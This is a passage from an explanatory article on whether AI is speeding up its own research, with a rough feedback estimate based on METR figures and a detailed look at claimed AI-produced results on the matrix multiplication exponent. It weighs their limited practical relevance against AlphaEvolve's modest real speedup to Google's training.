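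If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67, which gives *r* = 0.4. This calculation is rough because it rests on a guess and a possibility. METR also relied on private data and on Anthropic's own index of capability, so outsiders can't check the result. But if 0.4 is roughly right, the feedback needs to be only 2.5 times stronger to sustain itself, and Naam's estimate from two months earlier was too low or is already out of date.

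A company could double its research pace once and then stay at that pace, so the doubling doesn't prove that a runaway has begun. To tell, researchers would need to check whether each further gain in capability raises the pace again by at least as much.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems. In his view, persistence helps in both fields, and both contain many easy discoveries that nobody has had time to make. The comparison is good for tasks with a quick and exact score, such as making code faster, but weaker for deciding how to train a much larger model. The proof checker Lean can verify a very long proof in minutes, while a full training run can take months, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

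*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that models need practice to become good at most tasks, that the data for this practice often doesn't exist, and that automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. An AI could therefore become excellent at improving the mathematics and code behind AI without becoming equally good at diplomacy or running a factory. It could still use its better code to run more copies of itself, which would be valuable in fields where AI already works well.

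### A faster way to multiply matrices

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A theoretical advance in matrix multiplication might therefore seem an ideal example of AI improving itself.

The ordinary method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications, because each of the *n*² entries in the result needs *n* of them. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes fewer. If we cut each matrix into four blocks, the ordinary method needs eight block multiplications, while Strassen's needs seven but more additions. Applying the same method to the blocks, then to their blocks, and so on reduces the total to about *n*^2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

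In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication can be brought as close as we like to 9/4 (2.25). On 24 November the company claimed to have proved that no method can bring it below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers had expected the true value to be 2.

Researchers have checked the two halves of the claim to different extents. Several have proved the October result independently. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, which OpenAI's proof did not. The algorithm's main building block calculates *c* + 2 polynomial products with only *c* multiplications, though the polynomials become slightly longer. Pass's formula gives an exponent of about 2.37 for *c* = 10, which is roughly the old record, and about 2.26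 for *c* = 100. The exponent approaches 2.25 only as *c* grows without limit.

The November result also has a Lean proof, but it covers only methods without division, while OpenAI's paper allows division. By 30 November, Maier had found no report of an independent check or a specialist's assessment. He notes that OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts in October because of a sign error, although none had a Lean proof.

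Root.cz suggested that faster multiplication could fundamentally affect AI training if it works efficiently on real hardware. This is unlikely for the new algorithm because Pass describes its constants as "enormous". For *n* = 10,000, *n*³ is a trillion and *n*^2.25 is a billion, a thousandfold saving before the constant factor is included. A constant of 1,000 would cancel that saving. With a constant of a trillion, the new algorithm would be faster only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows, which no computer could store.

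Counting multiplications also leaves out much of the time and energy a computation takes. Processors use both to move numbers to and from memory, and AI chips have circuits designed for the ordinary method. An algorithm that does fewer multiplications but moves data in a complicated pattern can easily be slower. It may also increase rounding errors.

The claimed limit is just as remote from practice. Maier explains that, under this limit, any method needs at least *n*^(9/4) / 2 multiplications or divisions for every size of matrix. For *n* = 10,000, that is 500 million, one two-thousandth of what the ordinary method uses. Even if the theorem is correct, a much better method could exist at the sizes that matter, but the theorem doesn't show how to find one.

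AI has produced a smaller gain that companies can use. In 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that also simplified a chip circuit, had found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's hardware. The new method made one important routine 23% faster and cut training time for Google's Gemini models by 1%.
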